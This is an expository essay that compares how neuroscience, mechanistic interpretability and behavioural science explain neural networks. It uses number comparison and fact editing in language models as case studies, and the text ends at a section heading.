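# Neuroscience, machine learning and behavioural science as separate ways of explaining neural networks, and the case for joining them

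## What neuroscience, machine learning and behavioural science can each observe

A neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another through connections of differing strength. The units are living cells in a brain and numbers inside a computer program in an artificial neural network. A training procedure gradually adjusts the strengths of the artificial network's connections, called weights, until the network does well at some task. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, are artificial networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. No one writes down beforehand how a brain recognises a face or how a language model compares two prices. The explanation problem is to find out afterwards what the system computes, by what procedure, and with which of its parts.

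Three fields try to explain how neural networks work. Neuroscientists record and disturb brain activity. Machine-learning researchers trace the behaviour of trained artificial networks to the internal parts that cause it, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Behavioural scientists, who here include experimental psychologists, animal behaviour researchers and builders of cognitive models, set controlled tasks and infer the underlying processes from answers, errors and response times. The dispute over whether the three fields should join forces is largely about what each can observe alone.

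### Marr's levels, with a calculator

In 1976 the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that explaining an information-processing system requires answering questions at several separate levels. Most later writers use Marr's later three-level version. Researchers from neuroscience and machine learning (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) illustrate it with a cash register, and a pocket calculator works equally well as an example.

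The computational level covers what the calculator does and why: it adds numbers, such as 27 and 15 to get 42, perhaps because a shopkeeper needs totals. The algorithmic level covers how the calculator represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might store decimal digits and add them column by column from the right, carrying when a column's total exceeds nine, or it might do everything in binary. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as gears in an old machine and transistors in a newer one.

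An answer at one level leaves much open at the others. Knowing that a calculator adds is not enough to tell whether it uses decimal or binary, and a person could have its complete wiring diagram without noticing that it adds. Still, evidence from one level narrows the possibilities at another. If a calculator took longer on sums with many carries, we would have evidence, without opening it, that it adds column by column.

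A full account of a language model at one level can do little to explain its abilities. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) goes through the levels and finds that engineers understand the hardware, have the program (a series of matrix multiplications) and wrote the training objective. Yet engineers cannot predict from all this what the trained model will be able to do, because they don't know the procedure that training has left in the weights.

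A satisfactory explanation would describe a mechanism, meaning parts and activities organised so that together they produce the behaviour. Neither a list of parts nor a description of the behaviour is enough.

### What each field can measure and change

Neuroscientists have to choose between breadth and detail. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, covers a whole human brain at a resolution of about a millimetre, and a cube of cortex that size holds tens of thousands of neurons. In animals, calcium imaging makes individual cells light up as they fire, and researchers can follow very large numbers of them at once, but only in the tissue they can reach. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, use face recognition to show how much such recordings can explain. Researchers used imaging to locate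 face-selective regions in humans and then in monkeys, and when they recorded from the monkey regions with electrodes, they found dense clusters of face-selective neurons. At the time of the review, the field still had no definitive model of how those neurons enable face recognition.

Changing a brain is harder than recording from it. Researchers can damage a region, silence it temporarily or stimulate it, but these methods usually affect many cells at once, take a great deal of labour and, in humans, face ethical limits. Researchers also have no design document for the brain, and knowing its complete anatomy would not be enough to explain how it works. He and colleagues give the example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose full wiring diagram was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

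Nearly all of these obstacles disappear with an artificial network. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call such models "entirely transparent". A researcher can read every weight and every activation (the momentary output of a unit), run the same input twice with identical results, change one number and leave the rest alone, or train a fresh copy on different data. But researchers lack agreed standards for what counts as an explanation. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies stop after finding a component that causally affects the behaviour, without specifying the operation it performs. They say the same of many brain studies, so the problem evidently persists even with full access to the network.

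Behavioural scientists have become very good at studying a system without looking inside it. In psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what a subject perceives, an experimenter simplifies the stimulus until the response can depend on only one thing. By the 1930s, experiments of this sort had shown that listeners locate a sound partly by the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress used that result to propose an arrangement of nerve cells that could measure the delay, which gave anatomists and physiologists something definite to look for. The method also suits artificial networks. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, image-recognition networks were shown images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and relied more on the texture than on the shape. Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed this, because texture and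 shape indicate the same object in ordinary photographs.

Behavioural evidence provides no direct check on a system's internal workings. If two procedures give the same answers, with the same errors and delays, researchers cannot distinguish them from behaviour alone.

| Field | Computational level: what, and why | Algorithmic level: by what procedure | Implementation level: in which parts | What researchers can change |
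|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Must infer the goal from behaviour and evolution | Hypotheses from patterns in partial recordings | Direct but incomplete view of cells and regions | Regions or groups of cells, at high cost and with limited precision |
| Machine learning | Knows the training objective; has to discover the resulting abilities | Can test a proposed procedure by exact intervention | Every weight and activation | Any internal value, the training data, the design |
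| Behavioural science | Its strongest level: abilities, limits, characteristic errors | Indirect: errors and response times exclude some candidates | No view | The task and the stimulus |

### The basic tools

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use many of the same methods under different names. For example, to test whether a brain region or a layer of an artificial network encodes the size of a number, researchers record its activity for many numbers and fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the activities, that recovers the size. Neuroscientists call this formula a decoder, and interpretability researchers call it a probe. If it works on new cases, the activity contains information about the size. If the formula is a weighted sum, the next stage could extract that information in one step, but it may not do so. The formula can also pick up a different property that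 is correlated with size.

An encoding model predicts the activity of each recorded site from features of the stimulus: $r_i = \sum_j w_{ij} f_j$, where $r_i$ is the activity at site $i$, $f_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is a weight fitted to the data. Researchers score the model by how much of the variation in activity it accounts for on stimuli that were not used to fit the weights. They can also use the activations of an artificial network as the features, and the score then measures how well that network predicts the recorded brain activity.

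Representational similarity analysis compares systems without matching their units. Researchers measure how different a system's activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli (325 pairs for 26 stimuli), then correlate these differences with those from another system or a theory. A high correlation means that the same pairs are similar in both, but it gives no information about causes.

Finding causes requires intervening in the system. A neuroscientist makes a lesion or silences cells, and an interpretability researcher performs an ablation, for instance by setting a component's output to zero. Both then look at what the system can no longer do. Researchers can also add activity instead of removing it, by stimulating a brain or by steering an artificial network, which means pushing its activations along a chosen direction, perhaps one that a probe has found.

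Activation patching has no close counterpart in living brains. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) sets it out, the procedure takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on a normal input and stores its activations, runs it again on an input with the crucial element altered or destroyed, and then repeats this corrupted run with a single component's activation replaced by the stored one. The usual score is

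$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{normal} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term measures how strongly the model favours the original answer. Zero means that the component made no difference, and one means that restoring it alone brought the original behaviour back.

In interpretability, a feature is a direction in a network's activity that represents some property of the input or the task. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites each activity pattern as a combination of a few entries from a long list of candidate features. A circuit is a set of connected parts that, on the researcher's account, carries out one computation. The criteria for such a claim are faithfulness (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour), completeness (no contributing part is missing) and minimality (every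 included part contributes), and meeting all three is difficult. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, reports partial contributions from the parts it manipulates but does not claim to have established the three properties for a whole circuit.

### Deciding which of two numbers is larger: people

All three fields have studied how two numbers are compared, which is one of the simplest mental tasks. In the founding experiment, in 1967, Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer asked students at Stanford University to pick the larger of two digits between 1 and 9, quickly and accurately. According to *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022), the students took longer and made slightly more errors when the digits were close together, a result called the distance effect. This would be odd if people simply looked up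 the answer, since it is just as certain that 6 is larger than 5 as that 9 is larger than 1.

Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, measured the distance effect by having 33 people judge whether a two-digit number was larger or smaller than 55. The average response took 562 milliseconds. Below 55, each further step from 55 shortened the response by 3.57 milliseconds on average, so on the fitted line an answer to 11 comes about 150 milliseconds sooner than one to 54. Above 55, each step shortened it by 2.32 milliseconds.

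The classic explanation is a noisy mental number line. Suppose the mind places each number $n$ at the position $\log n$, with some random error. Two numbers $a$ and $b$ then lie $\log(a/b)$ apart, and the smaller the gap, the more the errors overlap and the harder the decision. The gap is 2.20 in natural logarithms for 1 and 9, and 0.18 for 5 and 6. The formula also predicts the size effect found in experiments, in which 8 and 9 (gap 0.12) are harder to tell apart than 1 and 2 (gap 0.69).

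But a different mechanism produces the same pattern. People may store digits more like words, linking each digit to the labels "small" and "large" according to how often it has been the smaller or the larger in a comparison. Nine is nearly always the larger, five is the larger about half the time, and people decide quickly when the two digits' labels differ strongly. *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2016) showed that a network of stored associations describes the human data as well as the number line does. With everyday digits, a digit's value and its association with "large" rise together, so researchers cannot use the distance effect to tell the two mechanisms apart. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more explanations equally well.

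To separate the effects of value and association, Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2017), in *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, taught people unfamiliar symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, leaving out the numbers between. The symbols for 3 and 7 are four steps apart in value but neighbours in association, because when only these six symbols are used, and equally often, 3 is the smaller number in 60 per cent of its comparisons and 7 in 40 per cent. In data from 19 participants, association accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in response times between pairs, compared with 54 per cent for value. Error rates did not separate the two explanations, which each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. The response-time result is fairly clear, but participants had only just learned the symbols, and digits familiar since childhood may not work the same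 way.

The data from Garsmeur and colleagues do not settle the question either. A compressed number line predicts the flatter slope above 55. It also predicts slower responses above 55, where the ratios to the reference are closer to one. People did respond more slowly there when they compared arrays of dots (815 milliseconds above 55, 743 below), but they were slightly faster there with written numbers (556 above, 568 below). Across participants, distance and size effects were correlated for dots but not for written numbers, except among those who showed both effects clearly. This could mean that everyone has two mechanisms or that different people rely on different ones.

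### Neurons for number

Recordings from the parietal and frontal cortex of monkeys show cells that respond most to a particular number. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* reports that, in two monkeys, 85 of 247 neurons (34.4 per cent) were selective for number alone, whether the number appeared as dots or as a learned sign. Each cell fired steadily less the further a number was from the one it responded to most. The distance effect follows from this, because 4 and 5 excite largely the same cells and 1 and 5 do not. The review *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes similar cells in humans and birds, with responses that grow broader for larger numbers, as the size effect would require.

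This looks like the noisy number line implemented in neurons. However, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons whose firing changes in a graded way with the number of items, from 2 to 32, rather than peaking at a particular number. The change occurs within a tenth of a second of the display appearing. A brain could compare numbers with these cells by checking which display changed the firing rate more. With cells that peak at particular numbers, it would have to work out which peak lies further along the scale. With some noise, either method gives a distance effect. Roitman and colleagues suggest that the graded cells may provide input to the peaked ones. Both kinds would then belong to one process, but it would still be unclear where the comparison takes place.

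Another problem is that the monkeys were mostly doing tasks that don't require judging which number is larger. In the parietal study they turned a number into a matching number of hand movements. *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* describes a task in which they had to respond when a second display showed the same number as the first. The recorded cells might be the ones a monkey would use to judge which number is larger, or they might hold a number in memory while other cells compare. Only an experiment that silences or stimulates the recorded cells during a comparison could decide, and even a clear result would not automatically apply to people reading digits.

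### Number comparison in language models

Language models do not hesitate as people do, so researchers need a substitute for response time, such as the model's confidence or its accuracy on hard pairs. The choice of substitute can affect what they detect. According to *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI's early model GPT-3 was so certain when comparing two numbers directly that no distance effect could appear. When it compared the sizes of animals, however, its confidence grew with the difference in size.

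In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) asked two open models of seven to eight billion weights to compare numbers, mixing formats ("three dozen" and "twenty-eight") to make the task harder. Llama needed a difference of roughly 20 per cent to tell two quantities apart reliably, which is within the human range. Mistral showed no such threshold. Inside the models, the distances between activity patterns for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 closely followed a logarithmic scale. At Llama's best layers, the correlation was between .93 and .96, compared with .51 to .69 for an evenly spaced scale.

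Cacioli's other results count against the idea that a mental number line produces Llama's human-like threshold, and suggest that the logarithmic arrangement may have little to do with how the model compares magnitudes. Mistral also has this arrangement but not the threshold, and both models arrange durations and lengths logarithmically but compare them no better than chance. When Cacioli pushed the activations along the direction of magnitude, the effect on comparisons in early layers was about 4.1 times that of a random push. In later layers, where the arrangement is clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

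The way numbers are written could also explain such similarities. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), models rated how similar pairs of numbers are, and their ratings blended numerical distance with the number of digit changes needed to turn one numeral into the other. On the second measure, 100 is close to 900 and far from 99. Cacioli tested part of this explanation and found that the number of digits in a numeral explains 8 to 15 per cent of the geometry, while magnitude explains 55 to 63 per cent, though counting digits does not measure how similarly two numbers are written.

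Probes leave a similar gap. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used probes to recover the size of numbers from the activations of several small models, with an error of about 2.3 per cent on simple synthetic text. When asked which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580, the same models were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The models may compare numbers by a route that bypasses the information the probes found, or they may use it and go wrong at a later step, but the probes' accuracy would be the same in either case.

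Researchers can learn more by intervening on a model's activations. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. In one example, the researchers gave the model 3 and 10 but inserted activations from a run on 60 and 10, and it answered 3. The inserted activations therefore carried over the position of the larger number, "the first one", rather than its value, 60. The model records the first number's size along a single direction in its activity. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies this to the position of the second number, where the two sizes add up to a point on a plane. Some units then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and others combine the results into one answer. Freezing twelve of the comparing units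 greatly weakened the effect of interventions on the plane.

The interventions showed that a straight direction accounts for most of the effect on the model's output, although the activity patterns for numbers in this model also lie on a curve. Someone looking only at the shape of those patterns might well have based a theory on the curve.

Hindupur and colleagues patched Qwen on pairs with different leading digits, such as 42 and 71, so that the effect would show in the first digit of the answer. In every such pair the tens digits alone settle which number is larger, so their success in steering the answer is compatible with a model that compares whole magnitudes or one that relies mostly on the tens. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that models use piecemeal rules of thumb in a related task, comparing quantities with units.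 The next experiment for Qwen is to run the same patches on pairs such as 42 and 47, where the tens digits match. The equivalent in a monkey would be to swap the activity for "four" with that for "seven" halfway through a comparison, which would require control of individual cells across a population that electrodes only partly sample.

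## The case for one science of brains and artificial networks

Several of the number-comparison studies ended in the same difficulty: two mechanisms fitted the results, and the researchers' own methods could not separate them. Supporters of a joint science regard this as the usual fate of a field that works alone. Their argument, with every step written out, is this:

1. A full explanation of a neural network covers all three of Marr's levels (what the system computes and why, by what procedure, and in which parts) and shows how the answers fit together.
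2. Evidence about one level leaves more than one answer open at the others.
3. Neuroscience, machine learning and behavioural science are each strong at only some of the levels.
4. Evidence from several levels rules out more candidate explanations than evidence from one.
5. No single field has both the access and the standards of explanation that all three levels require.
6. The fields should therefore work jointly.

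Different authors defend different parts of this argument, and some are writing about two fields rather than three. The first steps are fairly safe, as the calculator example showed.

Combining two kinds of evidence helps only if the second rules out explanations that the first did not. Suppose behavioural experiments rule out four of ten candidate explanations, and brain recordings also rule out four. Only two candidates remain if the recordings rule out a different four, but six remain if they rule out the same four, and the recordings have then added nothing. In the monkey studies of number, the second kind of evidence mostly failed to rule out further candidates, because both kinds of number cell predict the distance effect.

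Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a more successful case from human vision. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Recordings alone would have left all of those regions as candidate sources of the decision, and adding the behavioural data narrowed the candidates.

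### What the proposals ask for

Kriegeskorte and Douglas wanted cognitive science, computational neuroscience and artificial intelligence to work together to explain how brains produce cognition. They argued that each discipline has part of the answer. Cognitive scientists have models that perform mental tasks, but no account of how neurons could run them. Computational neuroscientists, who build mathematical models of nerve cells, can show how groups of neurons might keep something in memory or accumulate evidence for a decision, but not how such components combine to produce thinking. Engineers in artificial intelligence know how to combine components into a system that does something difficult, whether or not a brain does it the same way.

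One example used to argue for joining the fields is a child who sees an escalator for the first time. She immediately recognises the people and the steps, works out what the escalator is for, and forms a new concept from a single look, before she learns the word. Deep neural networks could account for the quick recognition. Bayesian models, which use the rules of probability to combine prior knowledge with new evidence, could account for learning a concept from one example, but they needed far too much computation to do it from a real scene. The brain does both on about 20 watts. In 2018, each of these two research traditions could explain about half of what the child did. Artificial networks have become much more capable since then, so the example is now dated.

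Kriegeskorte and Douglas also thought that specialists cannot simply divide the levels among themselves. Engineers design computers so that a programmer can ignore the circuits, but nobody designed brains that way. A brain's algorithm may therefore depend on details of its cells, and it may be impossible to understand the cells without knowing the task. The same worry applies to trained artificial networks, since nobody designed their weights to be readable either.

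They concluded that it is "difficult for any single lab to excel" at neuroscience, cognitive science and large-scale modelling, so labs should collaborate and share their tasks, data, models and tests. For instance, a psychologist who thinks that current models miss something about cognition would design a task that exposes the gap and supply human results as the standard to beat. This is a modest conclusion, about labs rather than whole fields. It also treats artificial intelligence mainly as a source of models of the brain, so it is less useful to a researcher who wants to explain a language model for its own sake.

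Sharing tasks and data is of limited use if researchers disagree about what counts as success. The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference started in 2017 with the aim of uniting what its founders called "disconnected communities". At that first meeting, the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo asked a panel whether they all had the same goal. Thompson recounts their answers in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to replicate animal intelligence in artificial systems. The neuroscientist Jackie Gottlieb wanted a solid, reproducible description of a system at one level of abstraction. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, thought the people there probably shared a long-term goal, even if they disagreed about what to do next.

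Thompson concludes that the fields need a single theory of explanation, with the same standard for explaining brains and programs. She wants it to treat learning as central to intelligence. It should allow the same process to run in different materials, as addition can run on gears or transistors, and no longer require explanations in terms of physical parts. It should also not cover the specific function a given network computes.

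Many researchers would find that last requirement hard to accept. Thompson's reason is that training the same network repeatedly produces different solutions that perform equally well, so the details of any one solution are not very informative. But an interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a particular chatbot is safe needs those details. A common theory could accommodate both views by treating what is stable across networks and what is peculiar to one network as separate questions, though it would then look less like a single theory.

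Her emphasis on learning points to a real gap. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms in trained networks, and much work remains on how and why training produces them. Marr's three levels have no obvious place for that question, and Vilas and colleagues mention a proposal to add separate levels for learning and for evolution.

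Vilas and colleagues' own proposal concerns two fields, interpretability and cognitive neuroscience, which is the study of how the brain carries out mental functions. They argue that interpretability researchers are facing problems that neuroscientists have already faced. One is where to begin. Some interpretability researchers hope to work upwards from the smallest parts of a network, without a prior theory. Neuroscientists tried something similar when they set out to map all the brain's connections, and critics say these projects promised far more than they delivered. Parts of the brain rarely matched mental functions one to one. Researchers who start without a theory also still have to choose which parts to look at and which behaviours to test, so they make assumptions anyway and are less likely to examine them.

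Vilas and colleagues' remedy is to fill in every level, which they illustrate with factual recall in a language model. At the computational level, the task is to complete a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as returning "Paris" when given "France" and "capital". One candidate procedure raises the score of everything associated with France (Paris, wine, the euro), does the same for capitals (Paris, Rome, Tokyo) and for the two together, then combines the scores and returns the highest-scoring answer. They then add a level between the procedure and the network's parts for the basic operations that the procedure uses. Here the operation is a key-value memory, in which one vector detects a pattern such as "France" and a paired vector adds the associated information. Finally, the researcher looks for layers of the network that could do this, and revises the procedure if there are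 none.

He and colleagues propose a similar framework for both brains and artificial networks. They sort the analytical tools of both fields by level, with behaviour at the top, so that researchers can see which question each tool helps answer and which questions nobody has asked yet. They expect this to lead to a unified effort to understand both kinds of intelligent system.

Some interpretability researchers also want a single discipline because the two fields have developed so similarly. Hu and colleagues trace the parallel in vision. Neuroscientists first looked for single cells that respond to an oriented bar or a face, then studied the information that many cells carry jointly, and later how the activity of a whole population changes over time. Researchers studying image-recognition networks also started with single units that detect objects, and later found that a unit's selectivity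 is a poor guide to its importance for the task. Keller and Eisenmann also see a hint of convergence in the fields' shared methods. These parallels don't go far enough to support a merger, but they do suggest that interpretability researchers could save a lot of time by reading the history of neuroscience, if they are repeating it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Vilas and colleagues support their case by contrasting a failure in interpretability with a success in neuroscience. The failure concerns facts stored in language models. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must somehow hold that connection in its weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether researchers can work out where to change a fact by finding where it is stored.

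They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, which in the Space Needle example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Then they restored the original activations in a few MLP layers at a time. Earlier research had identified these blocks of units as a likely store of facts.

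To change a fact they used ROME, a method that alters the weights of one chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.01 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

Edits were not most successful where tracing found the fact, although they should have been if the best place to edit a fact is the place that stores it. At layer 6, the method's default target, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

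These percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer in the experiment except the last one. When nearly every edit works, there is little difference in success for tracing to predict. The finding is still awkward, because many facts appeared to sit outside the layers that researchers had been editing successfully. Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing is no guide to which layer to edit, but not that it is a bad way to locate information. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by starting from a blurred subject and making the correct answer more likely, tracing results did become related to editing success. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

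According to Vilas and colleagues, researchers found a part of the model that carries factual information without working out, step by step, how the model produces its answer, and so they may have assigned that part the wrong job. In research on speech, by contrast, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood each structure's function better only after someone proposed a sequence of computational steps. Vilas and colleagues credit Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel's 2007 work with this advance, and suggest that interventions on the circuit for factual recall might have worked as predicted if researchers had mapped such steps onto it.

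There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Poeppel co-wrote it, so it is partly a judgement on his own work. It is also a single favourable case, so it doesn't show how many brain circuits stayed obscure after someone had proposed steps for them. Hase and colleagues' results also have another possible explanation. Storing a fact and overriding it may be different operations, with no reason to happen in the same place.

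Later in 2024, however, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran something close to a direct test in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. In three open models of seven to nine billion weights, they divided the recall of a fact into two stages. In the lookup stage, certain MLP layers add information about the subject, so the activity for an athlete's name comes to include the athlete's sport. In the extraction stage, other components pull the sport out and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues expected that methods like causal tracing, which measure effects only on the model's output, would tend to pick out components in the extraction stage. Editing those components might change the answer to one form of question but leave the knowledge available for another. So for the athletes they instead located the lookup layers by checking where a probe for the sport suddenly becomes accurate, and edited only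 those layers.

Models with these edits were less likely to give the old answer when the question was multiple-choice. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of the old facts, the models recovered the other half more slowly or not at all. Edits based on output tracing often did no better than adjusting the whole network, and sometimes did worse. The lookup and output-tracing methods could change the same number of weights, so the number of weights does not explain the difference.

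This is good evidence for working out the steps before intervening. It is weaker evidence for joining fields, because Guo and colleagues took their two stages from earlier interpretability research and needed nothing from psychology or neuroscience except a probe. The practical benefit is also unsettled. Localised unlearning means removing knowledge by changing only selected weights, and in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) still described its effectiveness as uncertain because it had not been thoroughly evaluated.

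### Does a field that spans all three levels already exist?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that no field has both the access and the standards for all three levels. Researchers developed cognitive computational neuroscience to provide both. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe its goal as building models that simultaneously perform real cognitive tasks, could plausibly run on neurons, and explain both brain activity and behaviour. NeuroAI, a looser name for research that combines neuroscience with artificial intelligence, has similar goals.

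The field also has results. Researchers trained deep networks to name the objects in images and compared them with inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps humans and monkeys recognise objects. By 2018 these networks provided the best available models of how that region represents images, and networks trained to classify objects did better than others. Their early layers resembled early visual areas, and their later layers resembled later ones. Researchers had also begun to use the networks to predict people's judgements of shape and similarity. Defenders of this research programme could fairly say that it covers Marr's three levels, because it has a task, a system that performs it, processing stages that match the anatomy, and a test against behaviour. They could also say that the joint science already exists and has its own conference.

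The joint science also has its own researchers. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson describes herself as a scientist who builds machine-learning models and runs experiments on humans. A single researcher can cover all three levels of an artificial network in one paper. Cacioli's study of number in language models combined a psychophysical threshold, an analysis of internal geometry and causal interventions. Anyone with a copy of an open model has complete access to it and can learn the psychophysics from a textbook.

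The usual reply is that work in these fields often uses an artificial network to predict the brain without explaining the network. Thompson illustrates the complaint with an example from hearing. A researcher wants to know whether part of the auditory system codes the frequency and timing of sounds separately or jointly. She can answer this by building a model for each possibility and seeing which better predicts the neural recordings. Suppose a network trained to classify natural sounds predicts the recordings better than any of her models. Nobody chose the network's features, so its success doesn't show what the auditory system codes. Critics say she now has two systems she doesn't understand instead of one. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, likewise start from the puzzle that people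 often call artificial networks black boxes, even though the networks capture brain responses better than anything before them and researchers can inspect every part.

*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, applies the complaint to Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses, and to brain foundation models, which are large networks trained on many brain recordings. It argues that such approaches "cannot on their own supplant explanation" and gives a medical example. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, but it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict that the Parkinson's symptoms will improve, but stopping the headaches with a painkiller should not affect that improvement. Finding the cause requires changing parts of the system and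 checking which predictions still hold.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the research on object recognition. The networks do recognise objects, so they are at least candidates for how a brain might do it, whereas a headache does nothing to relieve Parkinson's disease. The research lacks an account of how the networks recognise objects, which interpretability researchers try to provide. On this reading, cognitive computational neuroscience is most of a joint science, but interpretability research has yet to join it fully. Thompson is fairly hopeful, because she thinks deep networks are becoming easier to understand as researchers develop better tools and clearer questions.

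The reply still holds for much of this work in 2026. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) describes the tension between prediction and understanding as central to current debates about foundation models for neuroscience. It calls for models that support explanation, such as a model of decision-making with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, in which a researcher can change the inhibition and see how this affects the weighing of evidence. This call suggests that the field's large models do not yet support such explanation.

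But interpretability researchers cannot yet supply what is missing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls their field "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on mathematical principles. Keller and Eisenmann find that current explanations typically cover a narrow subset of a language model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. Hu and colleagues write that a general logic for drawing conclusions about mechanisms from interpretability results "remains missing", and propose rules of inference to fill the gap.

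The claim that no field spans the three levels therefore needs rewording, because at least one has been trying to since 2017 or earlier. It still seems true that no field regularly delivers explanations at all three levels by standards that its members share, although NeuroAI moves quickly and some of its studies may already do better than this. Research on artificial networks lacks only shared standards, since researchers have complete access to the networks. Brain research also lacks that access, and merging the fields would help only with the standards, because psychologists and programmers cannot make electrodes reach more cells.

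To agree on standards, researchers would also have to agree on how much weight to give behavioural evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should use every relevant source of data, including behaviour. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) raises a more basic doubt about whether examining the parts of a brain is the best way to discover the processes behind behaviour.

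## The case for starting from behaviour

Researchers who agree to pool their evidence still have to decide where to begin. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and four colleagues argued that researchers should usually begin with behaviour. An experimenter first varies the task and measures what the animal does, to work out what it is trying to achieve and which component processes it uses. The experimenter then looks for the neurons that carry out those processes. On this view, recording and silencing neurons are good ways to test a proposed process but poor ways to come up with one.

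According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found this obvious, but neuroscientists immediately began to debate it.

### Why manipulating circuits is not enough

With optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen cells respond to light, an experimenter can silence a group of cells in a mouse and watch a behaviour disappear. The result shows that the mouse needed those cells to produce the behaviour in that experiment, but not what the cells contributed. Krakauer and colleagues complain that papers often hide this gap with verbs such as "underlies", "regulates" and "mediates". They call these filler verbs, because "the circuit underlies the behaviour" only repeats the causal result in words that sound more explanatory. Someone could know which cells are necessary and still be far from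 knowing the rules needed to program a robot to do the same thing.

Brain activity and behaviour do not match up one to one. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, one circuit can take part in several behaviours, and an artificial laboratory task may produce activity that the animal never uses in normal life. A complete recording would therefore contain a huge number of patterns, with nothing to indicate which ones matter. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Bats fly without feathers, and someone who had examined only an ostrich feather would have no reason to think that flight existed. Studying feathers makes sense once we know that birds fly by flapping their wings.

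Mirror neurons are the paper's main cautionary example. These cells, first found in an area of the monkey brain that helps plan movement, fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do so. Many researchers concluded that the cells allow the monkey to understand the other's intention. But the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, so they could not support that conclusion. The criticism seems right, but it doesn't show that research has to start with behaviour. A researcher who found the cells before thinking about understanding could run the behavioural test later, and the evidence would be just as good.

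### Does the behavioural work really come first?

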